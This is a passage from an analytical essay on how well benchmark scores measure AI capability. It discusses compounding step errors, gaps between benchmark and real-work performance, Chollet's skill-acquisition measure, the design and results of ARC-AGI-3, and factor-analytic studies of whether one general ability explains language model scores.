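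Part of the explanation may be that errors accumulate. Suppose a project has 20 steps, and a system gets each step right 95% of the time. If the steps are independent and a single mistake ruins the project, the system completes about 36% of projects (0.95^20). The table shows how this percentage changes with the number of steps and the system's reliability on each step.

| Success on each step | Projects completed, 20 steps | Projects completed, 100 steps |
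|---|---|---|
| 95% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

A system that seems nearly perfect on isolated tasks can therefore fail most long projects. Conversely, a small gain on single tasks can produce a sudden improvement on whole projects. If a system's error rate falls from 5% to 1% per step, it completes 100-step projects about as often as it used to complete 20-step ones.

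If an agent were equally likely to fail in every minute of work, its success rate would have a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance on a one-hour task would have a 25% chance on a two-hour task and an 80% chance on a 19-minute one, so its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found that it was only a sixth to a quarter, which means success fell more gradually with task length than this model predicts. But METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites figures from that month that put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at about 55 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 20, close to the ratio the model predicts.

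The completion rate depends heavily on the assumption that steps fail independently. If a system averages 95% over 20 steps because it always succeeds on 19 and always fails on one, it will never complete the project. If it instead fails every step in 5% of attempts and no steps in the rest, it will complete 95% of projects. Other patterns of failure with the same average can produce almost any completion rate in between. METR's finding that GPT-5 always failed on a third of tasks near its horizon suggests that consistent failures are common, as one would expect from a jagged profile.

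Systems can also correct their mistakes. If the system in the example catches and fixes half its errors, its success rate on each step rises to 97.5%, and it completes 60% of projects. But *The Ineliminable Anchor* warns that models asked to reconsider can spoil correct answers. If the system also spoils 2% of its correct steps, it completes about 41% of projects. Errors can also make later errors more likely. In one set of experiments, this happened to models that answered without first reasoning at length, while the model Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate through 100 turns when it was allowed to reason.

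Accumulated errors can't account for the whole difference between scores on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index. If freelance projects were just longer versions of GDPval's seven-hour tasks, a system that succeeds on 47.6% of those tasks should complete about 30% of projects that take 11.5 hours. Half of the projects are shorter than that, and the system should do at least as well on them, so its overall score should be at least 15%, but the actual score was 2.5%.

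The kind of work must also matter. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval's tasks as ones that many professions share, such as writing, searching the web and administration. Their own index includes much more design, audio and video. When Sun and colleagues examined the failures of one Claude model on Agents' Last Exam, they found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, often because the model lacked specialized knowledge. Doing each step more carefully wouldn't fix a project that started with the wrong plan.

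A job involves more than a series of projects. An employee has to work out what needs doing, ask colleagues, remember what a client disliked last time and decide which request can wait. Benchmark designers remove most of this so that the task is clear and the result can be scored. Patwardhan and colleagues say that GDPval excludes work that depends on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge. They also report that models did worse when the instructions gave them less context. Mazeika and colleagues likewise exclude projects that require interaction.

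METR says that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs. Its human times reflect what a newcomer could do, its tasks are mostly about software and related fields, and most jobs involve dealing with people and have results that a program can't score. METR also found that agents did much worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program tested it.

Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward*, an older essay, argues that people overestimate AI because they test it only on tasks it is eligible to attempt. It compares AI to a robot that wins Olympic gold in skiing, gymnastics, swimming and climbing, and seems about to win everything, though it has never played a sport with an opponent or a teammate. The essay's examples of neglected tasks include managing a class of eight-year-olds and finding out why a team is underperforming.

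Some of these tasks are out of reach only because nobody has given the AI access to the information it needs. A model that could read a team's messages might diagnose the team's problems quite well. But testers can't assume that it would, or infer it from a score on tasks with complete instructions.

### Whether scores predict use at work

The best way to check what benchmark scores mean in practice is to give models real work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, not even the two that scored highest on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. High benchmark scores didn't guarantee acceptable work, at least at this one research organization.

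Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found a similar gap, with its models doing worse on real tasks from employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizons benchmarks imply are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times as long as Google's.

These ratios should be treated with caution because Naam compares the companies' data with horizons extrapolated from a general index of benchmark scores, not with METR's direct measurements. Part of the gap may also come from which people were timed. When METR tested its own software tasks, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code, and AI performance fit the contractors' times better. If OpenAI measured tasks by how long they take its experienced employees, this alone could reduce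 a ratio of 33 to somewhere between two and seven. The remaining gap would be large enough to mislead an employer who took the benchmark figure literally.

Models are particularly weak at work that requires judgment. In the November update, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

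Tasks that can be checked automatically are the easiest to train models on and the easiest to put in a benchmark. Models are therefore likely to improve faster on benchmarks than on work that is hard to check. A benchmark can still be accurate for the tasks it contains, but this difference is a reason to doubt that its results apply to other tasks.

An AI can still be useful without matching an employee. Patwardhan and colleagues consider an arrangement in which an expert tries the model first and does the work if the result isn't good enough. Suppose a task takes the expert seven hours and checking the model's attempt takes one. If the model succeeds 47.6% of the time, the expert spends an average of 1 + 0.524 × 7 = 4.7 hours, a saving of a third. Trying the model first saves time on average whenever its success rate exceeds the checking time divided by the working time, which is one seventh,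 or 14%, in this case.

By the same rule, an agent with a low score can sometimes be worth trying. If a freelance project takes a person 28.9 hours and checking the agent's work takes one hour, using the agent would save time on average at a success rate of only 3.5%. The first agents tested on the Remote Labor Index fell just short of that rate, and an hour might not be long enough to find the mistakes in a real project. But a modest improvement could make agents worth trying long before they could replace a freelancer.

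The effect on a whole organization is harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI speeds up research at the company, and Newsroom America reports that the speedup might be twofold. If that is right, models that still fall short of employees on many tasks are already having a large effect on work. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of it could be interpreted in several ways. Outsiders therefore can't check how closely the speedup matches what the benchmarks would have predicted.

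## The objection that collected skills are not intelligence

Tests of finished work show what a system can do when tested, but not how it acquired the skill. Chollet (2019) argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that such tests therefore can't measure intelligence. With enough training data or built-in knowledge, a developer can bring a system to almost any level of skill at one task, and skill reached this way is no evidence that the system could learn another.

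### Two ways to buy a skill

One way to give a machine skill without intelligence is to build in the knowledge it needs. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, but neither the program nor what its engineers learned from building it carried over to anything except similar board games.

The other way is to supply more training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores an enormous table of situations, each with the right response, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the nearest stored one. It hardly generalizes, yet with unlimited data it could master any video game. A real example is OpenAI Five, which trained on 45,000 years of play at the video game Dota 2 and beat top human players. Once the public could play against it, people who weren't champions found strategies within days that beat it reliably.

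Skill is much better evidence of intelligence in people than in machines. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it, using abilities that would also have served for many other things. But if an engineer solves an IQ puzzle and writes the solution as a program, the program will pass, and its success will show only the engineer's intelligence. Chollet concludes that a task can demonstrate intelligence only if the task is to learn a broad range of other tasks.

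Chollet accepts that skill is the right measure when people want only the specified task done, so counting tasks still has some use. A shop that needs only its current invoices processed has no reason to care how much practice the system had. The objection starts to matter when a supplier changes its invoices or the shop wants the system to do something else.

In *AGI as Second Being*, Wang and Ji (2025) argue that wide ability without depth is only imitation. Their version of the objection is more philosophical than Chollet's, which includes a formula.

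### Priors, experience and difficulty

Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks, and takes four things into account:

- Scope is the set of tasks that count and that the system is able to learn. Each has a value.
- Priors are the share of a task's solution that the system already contains before training.
- Experience is the relevant information, new to the system, that it receives during training.
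- Generalization difficulty is how far the solution goes beyond both what the system started with and the simplest program that would have handled the training examples.

To illustrate the last of these, suppose a learner sees two points on a line, −0.75 labeled "false" and 0.15 labeled "true". The simplest rule that fits is "true if above zero". If the next point is −0.1 and is labeled "true", that rule fails, but a learner that had kept both points and copied the label of the nearer one would be right.

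For a single task and a single course of training, the formula comes to

value × skill × generalization difficulty / (priors + experience)

The full version averages this over the possible courses of training and over the tasks in the scope. In a hypothetical example, a supplier adopts a new invoice format, and three systems all end up processing it equally well. Each invoice that a system can still learn from adds 0.02 to its experience. The table omits value and skill because they are the same for all three.

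| System | Priors | Invoices needed | Experience | Generalization difficulty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.2 | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.00 |
| Slow learner | 0.2 | 100 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.18 |
| Preprogrammed | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three would score the same on a test of skill. On this measure, the quick learner scores more than five times as high as the slow one, and the preprogrammed system scores zero because its developers had already built in the whole solution. Even so, the shop might well prefer the preprogrammed system because it works from the first day.

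So the formula measures something narrower than what most people mean by intelligence, which includes what a person already knows. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, casts doubt on reducing the everyday notion to skill-acquisition efficiency, though it accepts that such efficiency is a sign of intelligence. Chollet offers his definition as a goal for researchers and doesn't claim that it is the only correct one.

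As with Legg and Hutter's measure, nobody can calculate the score exactly, and someone has to choose the scope and the values. Under the formula, the system also starts each task with only its built-in priors, so nothing it learned on one task helps with the next. Chollet says that researchers could extend the definition to cover lifelong learning.

### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues say their proposal, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), is closest to Chollet's. They define SAI as the ability to learn to exceed people at anything people can do, and also to learn useful tasks that people can't do. Their measure is how quickly a system acquires new skills.

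Unlike Chollet, Goldfeder and colleagues don't want human intelligence to be the standard. Programs that improve by playing against themselves, for example, can overtake people without imitating them. They think a catalogue of tasks is no better, because there is no end to the possible skills.

Goldfeder and colleagues admit that their proposal doesn't define usefulness precisely. They mention economic value and social agreement as candidates but leave the choice to others because, they say, it hardly affects their argument. The choice would affect a system's score, however. A system that learns accounting software in an hour but never learns to calm a crying child would do better if usefulness meant market wages than if it meant what most people think important.

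They also don't specify a unit of speed. Suppose one system learns the new invoice format in an hour from 10,000 examples, and another takes a day but needs only ten. The first is 24 times as fast, but the second needs a thousandth as many examples. If the supplier sends 50 invoices a year, only the second can learn the format. A tester could also measure the computing power or money each system uses.

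Measuring only the speed of adaptation also rewards skill a system already had. The preprogrammed system in the table adapts to the new format immediately, so it would rank as the most intelligent of the three unless the tester controlled for what it knew at the start. Chollet's formula does this, but the definition of SAI doesn't.

To measure how long a system takes to learn a task, a tester needs to know when it has learned it. For human tasks, SAI's criterion is doing better than people, so the tester needs a human baseline.

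Adaptation can also be observed only on particular tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues criticize OpenAI's charter because testing it would take an ever-growing set of benchmarks, but "any task humans can do" is at least as long a list. Testers could draw a sample of new tasks and time how long the system takes to learn them. Sampling would work just as well for the charter's definition, so definitions based on learning change what the tester records for each task but don't make assessment easier.

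### Puzzles meant to resist practice

The ARC-AGI series is the main attempt to test this kind of learning. Chollet based the first version on "core knowledge", a set of assumptions that some developmental psychologists think people are born with. It covers the persistence of objects, the difference between things and agents with goals, small numbers and simple geometry. If each puzzle is new and requires only this knowledge, stored facts and practice should not help much.

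This worked for several years. The winner of a 2020 contest solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search through possible programs. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, needed longer chains of reasoning and took people about 300 seconds per puzzle instead of 30. The best contest entry that year scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner in December 2026 scored 91.25%.

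Some of the progress on these puzzles may come from training on many similar ones rather than from greater intelligence. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes how a developer could do this by having a model invent and solve millions of similar puzzles, checking the answers automatically and training the model on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, it presented the puzzles as grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC or colors. The model's reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, which matches ARC's color code. This shows that the model's training data included ARC material, but not how much that material raised its score.

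### The design of ARC-AGI-3

For the third version, the foundation replaced the static puzzles with games. A player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colors, and can press a few keys or select a cell. Nobody explains the controls, the rules or the goal. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The first level is easy so that players can find out how the game works, and in later levels they must combine what they learned earlier.

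The designers also tried to keep the games different from one another. As a practical check, they considered two games too similar if a single program that solved both was less than half as long as two separate programs, one for each game, put together. They also rejected any level that a player making random moves would win more than once in 10,000 tries.

The 25 public games serve only as a demonstration, and the 110 private ones are harder and deliberately unlike them. Half of the private games are for testing commercial models and half are for the annual competition.

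The foundation tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two of them finished every level. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that somebody solved each one. A typical person would almost certainly get stuck in some of them.

The score compares the number of moves the AI makes on a level with the human baseline, and squares the result:

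level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

An AI that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many would get 1%. To save money, the foundation stops a commercial model at five times the baseline. Beating the baseline earns a small bonus, but the score for a game can't exceed 100%. Later levels carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the levels count for 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15 of the total, so an AI that matches the baseline on the first three and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it had needed twice as many moves on those three levels, it would score 10%.

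Only moves in the game count. A model can reason for as long as it likes between them.

### From under 1% to 100%

At the launch in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 0.20% and xAI's Grok 4.20 0.10%. A model that matched the baseline on only the first level of every five-level game would have scored nearly 7%, so these models were usually failing even the introductory levels.

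The foundation had decided not to give models a special harness on its official leaderboard, since people play the games without one. Its early tests supported that decision. With a harness from a team at Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but still scored 0% on another. The foundation concluded that scores obtained with such a harness mostly reflect how well its designers know the games, which is Chollet's point about the engineer and the IQ puzzle.

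OpenAI objected to the official setup on other grounds. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in that setup, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) kept the reasoning and had the model summarize old material when its context filled up. Unlike a harness built by someone who has studied the games, these settings contain no advice about how to play them. ARC Prize replied that using the same setup for every company keeps the comparison fair.

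By September it was reporting both kinds of result.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | None reported |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | About three times as high, in OpenAI's own test |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Many reports of Astra's launch compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that The Next Web's own coverage had made the same mistaken comparison. In the standard setup, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement for a few weeks.

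Oddly, Astra scored higher in the standard setup when it didn't reason at all (35.2%) than when it reasoned a little before each move (17.5%). This is probably because a model without hidden reasoning does more of its thinking in its visible notes, which the standard setup keeps. In the adapted harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% however much it reasoned. The standard score therefore reflects how well a model takes notes as well as how fast it learns.

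Smaller systems have made progress too. Faisal reports that the winner of the 2026 competition on ARC-AGI-3, in which entries run without internet access, scored 72.56%. The competition uses different private games and limits on computing, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Astra's.

### What a perfect score shows

ARC Prize had expected people to need fewer moves than AI even after AI could finish the games, but it acknowledged that it was wrong. In the adapted harness, Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a model of this kind understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

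It still doesn't call Astra AGI. It said at the launch that a perfect score would not be proof. Its definition requires a system to acquire *any* skill a human can, and one family of games can't establish that. The games are also predictable worlds with fixed rules and a definite goal, unlike most of life. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, agrees that the result is impressive but expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. The key question for Marcus is how robustly Astra can model unfamiliar situations.

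ARC Prize has always described its series of tests as a measure of whatever gap remains between AI and people, and such a measure has to change when the gap does. Its plan for a harder test fits that description, though a critic could complain that it is changing the standard. Because each test can only show that a gap remains, no single ARC test can confirm that AGI has arrived.

Players use moves both to find out the rules and to carry out a plan, but *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats efficiency in moves as efficiency in learning. One player might explore for ten moves and then take 40 clumsy ones to finish, while another explores for 25 and finishes in 25 more. Both would get the same score, though the first learned the rules faster. Some of Astra's lead may therefore come from better planning rather than faster learning.

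Perception may matter as well. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that it affects results on ARC-AGI-3 more than planning does. The foundation disagrees, because the Duke harness raised the same model's score so much without changing its input. However, that harness let the model analyze the grids with its own code, which could have made up for poor perception.

In terms of Chollet's formula, the number of moves reflects experience but not priors. Chollet wrote in 2019 that testers shouldn't use a test of this kind on systems with more extensive priors than it assumes. A model trained on a large part of the internet, including a great deal about video games and programming, surely has more extensive priors. The participants had presumably played video games too, but not thousands of them. ARC Prize also can't see what a company trains its models on, so it can't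 rule out practice on similar games. Such practice would help less on the private set, because its games are strange, but it would still help somewhat.

Measuring efficiency by cost gives a different ranking, with people still far ahead. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 for each of the 55 games. The human participants received about $13 per game they tried, plus $5 for each one they solved. However, prices for a given level of AI performance tend to fall.

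Even so, the result is not trivial. *ARC-AGI-3* said in the spring that models still depended on task-specific training. Astra's success on private games, with no instructions, is strong evidence against the simplest form of that claim.

### The rate at which a system adds tasks

Supporters of task accumulation can use the objection to support their own view. If intelligence is how fast a system gains skills, then it can be measured by how fast a dated list of the system's skills grows. Goldfeder's group dismisses such lists, but nobody could measure the speed of adaptation without keeping one.

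Developers can use more training data to increase the raw speed at which a system gains skills, though, just as they can to increase skill itself. Suppose one company adds 200 tasks to its system in a year, using 50,000 examples for each, and another adds 40 tasks with 50 examples each. A customer would prefer the system with 200 new tasks. But the second company's system needed only one-thousandth as many examples per task, so it is more likely to succeed at a task with little data.

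The new tasks also have to differ substantially from those already on the list. A system that translates into Spanish can probably learn Portuguese with little extra training, and a developer could add hundreds of such variants. Testers could use the same check as ARC's designers and count two tasks separately only if a solution to both is nearly as long as two separate solutions combined. For office work they would have to estimate this, perhaps by measuring how much training on one task reduces the number of examples needed to learn the other.

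The rate at which a system accumulates skills is good evidence of adaptability if an outsider picks the tasks after the developer has finished the system, and records how many examples, how much computing and how much human help each task takes. This measure comes close to what Chollet wants. The two sides would then disagree mainly about what to use the rate for, since a supporter of task accumulation would still judge a system for a particular job by its skill at that job.

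### Whose learning it is

The best score in the standard setup of ARC-AGI-3 rose by more than 60 percentage points between March and September. The score rose because companies trained and released new models, not because Opus 4.6 learned to play in those months.

Whether retraining counts as the system's own learning depends on what is counted as part of the system. In Chollet's terms, an algorithm that trains networks to play games is an intelligent system, and a finished network is only a "skill program", a record of what the algorithm achieved. On this reading, when a model's weights are fixed, the learner is the process that produced it. In practice that process includes the engineers who choose the data, write the tests and decide which failures to fix. The growth of the list from one release to the next is therefore more a measure of the company than of the model.

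Someone forecasting which jobs AI will do in three years should still look at the combined speed of companies and models. It hardly matters to a displaced bookkeeper whether the company or the model did the learning. Engineers will also account for less of the progress as models take over more of the research.

But the shop that gets a new invoice format on Monday can't wait for the next release. It needs a system that learns in use, and a simple test for this is to see what the system learns while its developer does nothing.

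By this test, current models do learn. Astra worked out the rules of each game as it played and recorded them in a compact notation of its own. When ARC Prize tried it in a harness where it could write code, it tackled a maze game with guards by writing a program for finding its way, then adding others for combat, for moving patrols, and for checking its predictions against what happened. The agent in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) learns without any training of its weights on the test games. It keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts, and can consult them after the original text has dropped out of its context.

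A model can also learn during use by changing its weights. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) describes systems that train on an individual puzzle during the test, and reports that they can outperform models that were trained only beforehand.

These examples show learning within a single game or puzzle, but not that a system gets better at learning over time or keeps a skill for long. Saved files may help it keep a skill, although Hendrycks and colleagues would regard them as a workaround. ARC-AGI-3 can't settle either question because it scores each game separately, much as Chollet's formula assumes the system starts fresh on every task.

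A tester could measure continual learning directly by giving a system 50 unfamiliar tasks in a row, with no help from its developer, and giving a fresh copy only the last one. If the experienced system needed fewer examples than the copy to learn that task, its earlier learning had carried over. A month later, the tester could check whether the system could still do the first task.

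## Whether one underlying ability explains scores across tasks

Testing a system on 50 unfamiliar tasks is expensive. Five would be enough if their results predicted the other 45, which depends on whether scores on different tasks rise and fall together. If a single ability lies behind most of the scores, a buyer can learn most of what they need from one number, and long task lists are largely redundant. The buyer needs a separate score for each ability if there are several unrelated ones.

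One ability cannot explain all the differences between systems A and B in the office example. A handles more customer emails correctly than B but fails more price negotiations. If both results depended on a single ability, the system with more of it would do better at both tasks, apart from luck.

### Spearman's factor and Thomson's alternative

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed that a single general ability, which he called g, causes this. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports that a common factor typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in test scores between people. Psychologists who build separate sets of tests get g scores that correlate above 0.95, so the factor doesn't depend much on which tests they choose.

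In 1916 Godfrey Thomson proposed a way that scores on different tasks could correlate without a general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small components, all equally important, and a person's strength in one is unrelated to their strength in the others. Each task draws on a random 600 of them, and the score is the sum of the person's strengths in those 600. Any two tasks then share about 360 of their 600 components, and the correlation between their scores equals that fraction, about 0.6.

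Factor analysis can't distinguish Thomson's theory from Spearman's. If one task draws on a share p of the components and another on a share q, the two correlate at √(p × q). A single general ability would produce the same correlations if the tasks had loadings of √p and √q. A psychologist who analyzed Thomson's 60% tasks would therefore find a common factor that explains 60% of the variance, although nothing in the imagined mind corresponds to it.

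The factor would still be useful for prediction. A person's total across all 1,000 components correlates at about 0.77 with the score on any one task, so someone with a high total will probably do well on another task. Krakauer distinguishes between g as a statistical regularity, which is well established, and g as a cause, which psychologists still dispute.

Under Spearman's theory, anything that raises g helps with every task, whereas under Thomson's, training helps only with tasks that use the trained components. If Thomson is right, performance on a task that uses entirely different components could be surprising.

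### Factor studies of language models

Researchers have applied the same methods to AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of mental tests. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension (explaining 33% of the variance), the ability to predict text (31%) and reasoning (17%). The sample was small and the statistical fit was poor, but a second method that copes better with small samples gave much the same grouping.

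Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found one dominant factor in the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. This general factor explained 66% of the variance, and the average correlation between tests was 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 in people. Their planned structure, with four narrower abilities below the general one, did not produce a usable result, so they fitted a different one after seeing the data. Most of the models were small, with a median of about 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

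These results conflict less than they seem to. The 27 tasks in the 2023 study by Burnell and colleagues had an average correlation of 0.56, so a single dimension could capture at least (1 + 26 × 0.56)/27, or about 58%, of the variance. The researchers divided the variance among three correlated factors.

Later studies mostly found one large dimension too. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) reports a single general factor on the leaderboards of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026), one factor explained almost 70% of the variance, though up to three dimensions were larger than chance would produce. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analyzed popular benchmarks, and *AGC-Bench* (2026) tested creativity. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General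 Capability + Claudiness* used the data behind its own index of AI capabilities.

| Study | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues (2023) | 29 | 27 tasks | 33%, with two other factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 tests | 66% |
| Epoch AI | Not stated | Benchmarks from 2023 onward | About half |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 benchmarks | 75% |
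| *AGC-Bench* | 83 | Six areas of creativity | 82% |
| Krakauer | 19 | Five benchmarks | 90% |

The percentages aren't strictly comparable. Some of the researchers used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variance. It gives a higher percentage when there are fewer tests. If every pair of tests correlates at 0.6, the largest component explains 68% of the variance with five tests but only 62% with 27. Epoch AI also had to fill in missing scores using scores from the five most similar models, which may have made the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

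The creativity result doesn't depend on a few unusual cases. It was stable when the researchers left out one of the six areas or drew random subsets of 60 models. But all the subsets came from the same population, so these checks can't show why the scores are correlated.

### Progress over time, size and developers' priorities

Models have improved at almost everything since 2019, which is enough to produce high correlations between benchmark scores. On its page about correlations between benchmarks, Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.73, and the figure is nearly as high for benchmarks in different fields as for those in the same field. But it warns that models released far apart in time will rank similarly on almost any benchmark. For example, GPT-2 XL, from 2019, would score lower than Claude Opus 4.5, from 2025, in any subject.

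Testing a narrow range of models lowers the correlation between tests. Suppose two tests correlate at 0.8 across all models. Among models whose scores on the first test vary only a third as much, the correlation falls to about 0.4, even though the tests are the same.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of time by predicting each model's score from its release date and analyzing only what was left over. The largest component then explained 77% of the variance, down from 90%. Progress over time therefore accounts for part of the common factor but probably not most of it.

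Krakauer also argues that the factor has weakened as models have become more specialized. On four benchmarks, the largest component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% in the next generation, and 64% among models released from September 2024. But the last figure comes from only four models, whose scores can vary along at most three dimensions. The largest component must therefore explain at least a third of the variance even if the benchmarks are unrelated, and chance usually raises that share considerably. Some of the benchmarks were also becoming too easy by then, which narrows the range of scores and weakens correlations.

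Krakauer also removed the common factor from five benchmarks, found that most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and took this as a sign of specialized abilities. This argument has a similar problem, because removing the largest component from five equally correlated tests always leaves an average correlation of −0.25. The better evidence for specialized abilities is that competition mathematics remained strongly correlated with advanced science (0.59), and grade-school arithmetic with programming (0.53).

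Kearns (2026) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis, that the dominant common factor in such studies is largely a proxy for model size. Kearns built a statistical model in which a language model's size affects several abilities, and those abilities affect its scores. It fitted the data better than ordinary factor analysis, and the dominant factor disappeared.

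In Ilić and Gignac's data, size correlated with the general factor at 0.54, so it explained only about 29% of the variance, or roughly 35% allowing for the diminishing benefits of size. Size could also be a cause of general ability rather than a competing explanation, if bigger networks are better at everything because they learn better. Brain development might play the same role in people. Kearns argues that a tester learns little about abilities from a score that mainly reflects size, which the developer already knows.

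Developers' priorities could also produce a common factor. Epoch AI's post contrasts a "deep" world, in which one ability underlies performance on apparently unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" one, in which developers work on many separate abilities because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both, but progress would cost more in the contingent world because developers would have to pay for each improvement separately.

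The post's evidence for the contingent world is a second, much smaller dimension, nicknamed "Claudiness". Models that score high on it do well at operating computers and completing office tasks but are weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. The top five were all versions of Claude, and GPT-5 was at the other end. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, which apparently didn't make its models exceptional at mathematics. However, the second dimension was only borderline significant.

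Epoch AI suggests testing models on an unusual task that wasn't in their training data, to see whether the results follow the general dimension. Such a test is hard to find because outsiders don't know what the training data contains.

Changes that improve one ability without improving others are more informative than correlations. In the 2023 study, models trained to follow instructions tended to reason better but predict text worse, and a single ability could not have moved in both directions. However, the study compared existing models and was not an experiment in which researchers changed one thing at a time.

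### Whether reasoning puzzles predict practical performance

Dhar and colleagues, who want evaluators to measure average performance over tasks instead of intelligence, say that a good test of abstract reasoning doesn't predict which models people find useful, as it should if one ability explained most scores. They compared models' scores on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 with their ratings on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, and with their performance on elementary science questions, programming questions, and a task of extracting names and other details from text. Models that did better on the ARC puzzles weren't necessarily better at the rest.

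This is weak evidence against a common factor. Dhar and colleagues compare trends in charts, and their text gives neither a correlation coefficient nor the number of models. If most of the models were recent and strong, their narrow range of ability alone would have weakened the correlations. Most models also scored near the bottom of ARC-AGI-2 in 2025, where small differences mean little. Elementary science questions have the opposite problem because strong models get nearly all of them right.

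LMArena is also an odd measure of practical performance. Voters may prefer an answer because it is friendly, well formatted or confident, none of which requires much reasoning, so a low correlation between LMArena and ARC scores would be unsurprising even if general ability existed. A fairer comparison would test a wide range of models on finished work with a clear standard, such as GDPval's tasks.

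Even so, the comparison gives a buyer choosing among a few leading models some reason not to assume that the one with the highest puzzle score will be best at extracting data from contracts.

### How one factor can coexist with a jagged profile

Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 full marks for mathematics and zero for storing new memories. The ADeLe Team, which developed a set of ability scales for AI, thinks accepting such jagged profiles is inconsistent with the claim that language models have only one to three underlying abilities. But both can be true, because those underlying abilities describe how models differ from one another, while a jagged profile usually describes how models differ from people.

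| | Emails handled correctly | Invoices | Negotiations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 50% | 60% | 10% |
| Medium model | 70% | 80% | 20% |
| Large model | 90% | 100% | 30% |
| Experienced clerk | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Across the three models, scores on every pair of tasks correlate perfectly, so one factor explains all of the variance. But every model is far worse than the clerk at negotiation, which the correlations don't show.

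The ADeLe Team correctly points out that an ability can't show up as a factor if all the models in the sample have it, or if none do. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing memories, so no analysis of models like these would reveal memory as a separate ability. The same analysis could give a different answer once some models could store memories.

A common factor among models may also differ from the one found in people. Ilić and Gignac mention that researchers have found general factors in dogs, orangutans and deer, but researchers do not conclude from this that these animals reason like people. In Ilić and Gignac's own data, tests of reading and of specialized knowledge formed one group, whereas the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model of human intelligence lists these as separate abilities. Even if the tests had the same loadings for models and people, this would not show that they measured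 the same thing in both unless measurement invariance also held.

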